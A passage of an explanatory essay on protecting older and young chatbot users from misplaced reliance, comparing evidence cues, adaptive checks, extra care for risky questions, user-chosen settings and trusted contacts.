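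A check needs to give users something they lack. Someone who has forgotten what their prescription says gains little from a reminder to be careful, but could spot a wrong dose if the prescription appeared beside the advice. Since checking adds to a person's workload and can take older people longer, the assistant shouldn't put a time limit on it.

Payments are harder for a chatbot to protect, because someone can send money through a bank without mentioning it to the chatbot. Banks could help by checking very large transfers, since a few very large losses account for most of the money that older people report losing to fraud.

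The assistant can also misjudge the stakes. Someone who asks whether grapefruit is healthy may not mention taking a statin that interacts with it, and a check applied only to questions about medicines would miss the risk.

### Letting users choose their protections

Users know things about themselves that a system can't easily infer, such as a tendency to panic about symptoms or a recent encounter with fraud. They could ask an assistant to always show its evidence, use larger print, or pause before discussing payments. They can make these choices while calm, and the assistant needs to store only the choices, not the reasons.

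Letting people choose the form of a safeguard can also make them less likely to resist it. The older people who opened their pill containers just to prevent Honeywell's reminder calls might have accepted a type of reminder they had chosen themselves.

But the people who most need protection may not choose it. Interviews in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* suggest that some students overrate their understanding of AI because they have used it for homework. These students may see no need for extra checks.

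Some settings may also appeal most to the people they could harm. In *I am here for you* (2025), young adolescents liked a chatbot with a warm, relational style more than their parents did. Adolescents who preferred this style tended to report worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety. The study did not measure later harm, and a warm reply may comfort a lonely teenager. Still, the findings are a reason not to leave the choice of tone entirely to young users.

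Many people never open the settings, so the defaults matter more than the range of options. A company could turn on the easiest protections for everyone and let adults turn them off.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact covers only the risk of suicide. A similar option for money could let an 80-year-old man ask the company to tell his daughter about any large payment he discusses. He would decide what she could learn, and the company wouldn't have to guess whether he was confused.

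Naming a trusted contact protects only people who have someone suitable to name. The contact may be a relative who is taking the user's money, so users need a private way to remove a contact. The service also has to store the contact's details and get their consent. An alert that fails can be worse than none if the family relies on it, as the tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggest.

### How the approaches compare

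| Approach | Likely benefit | Data needed | Who is left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cues for everyone | More intention to check, and better decisions if confidence labels are accurate | None about the user | People who ignore the cues or can't judge the evidence |
| Responding to behaviour | Fewer wrong reliance decisions in small experiments | Trust ratings or records of behaviour | People whose trust the system misjudges |
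| Extra checks for risky questions | More care where errors do most harm, though the evidence is indirect | The question and relevant details | People whose risky question looks ordinary, or who act outside the chatbot |
| Users' own choices | Protection that fits the person, though the evidence is indirect | Settings and any contact's details | People who don't expect to need help or have nobody to name |

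An assistant can combine these approaches. It makes sense to start with showing evidence and checking risky answers, because they require little or no information about the user. Inferring how much a user trusts the assistant is harder to justify until it works better and companies can do it without keeping a profile.

None of the four can enforce a rule that depends on age, such as a ban on sexual role-play with minors. To enforce such a rule, a service has to ask users their age, accept the age a parent has set on the device, check a document, or apply the restriction to everyone.
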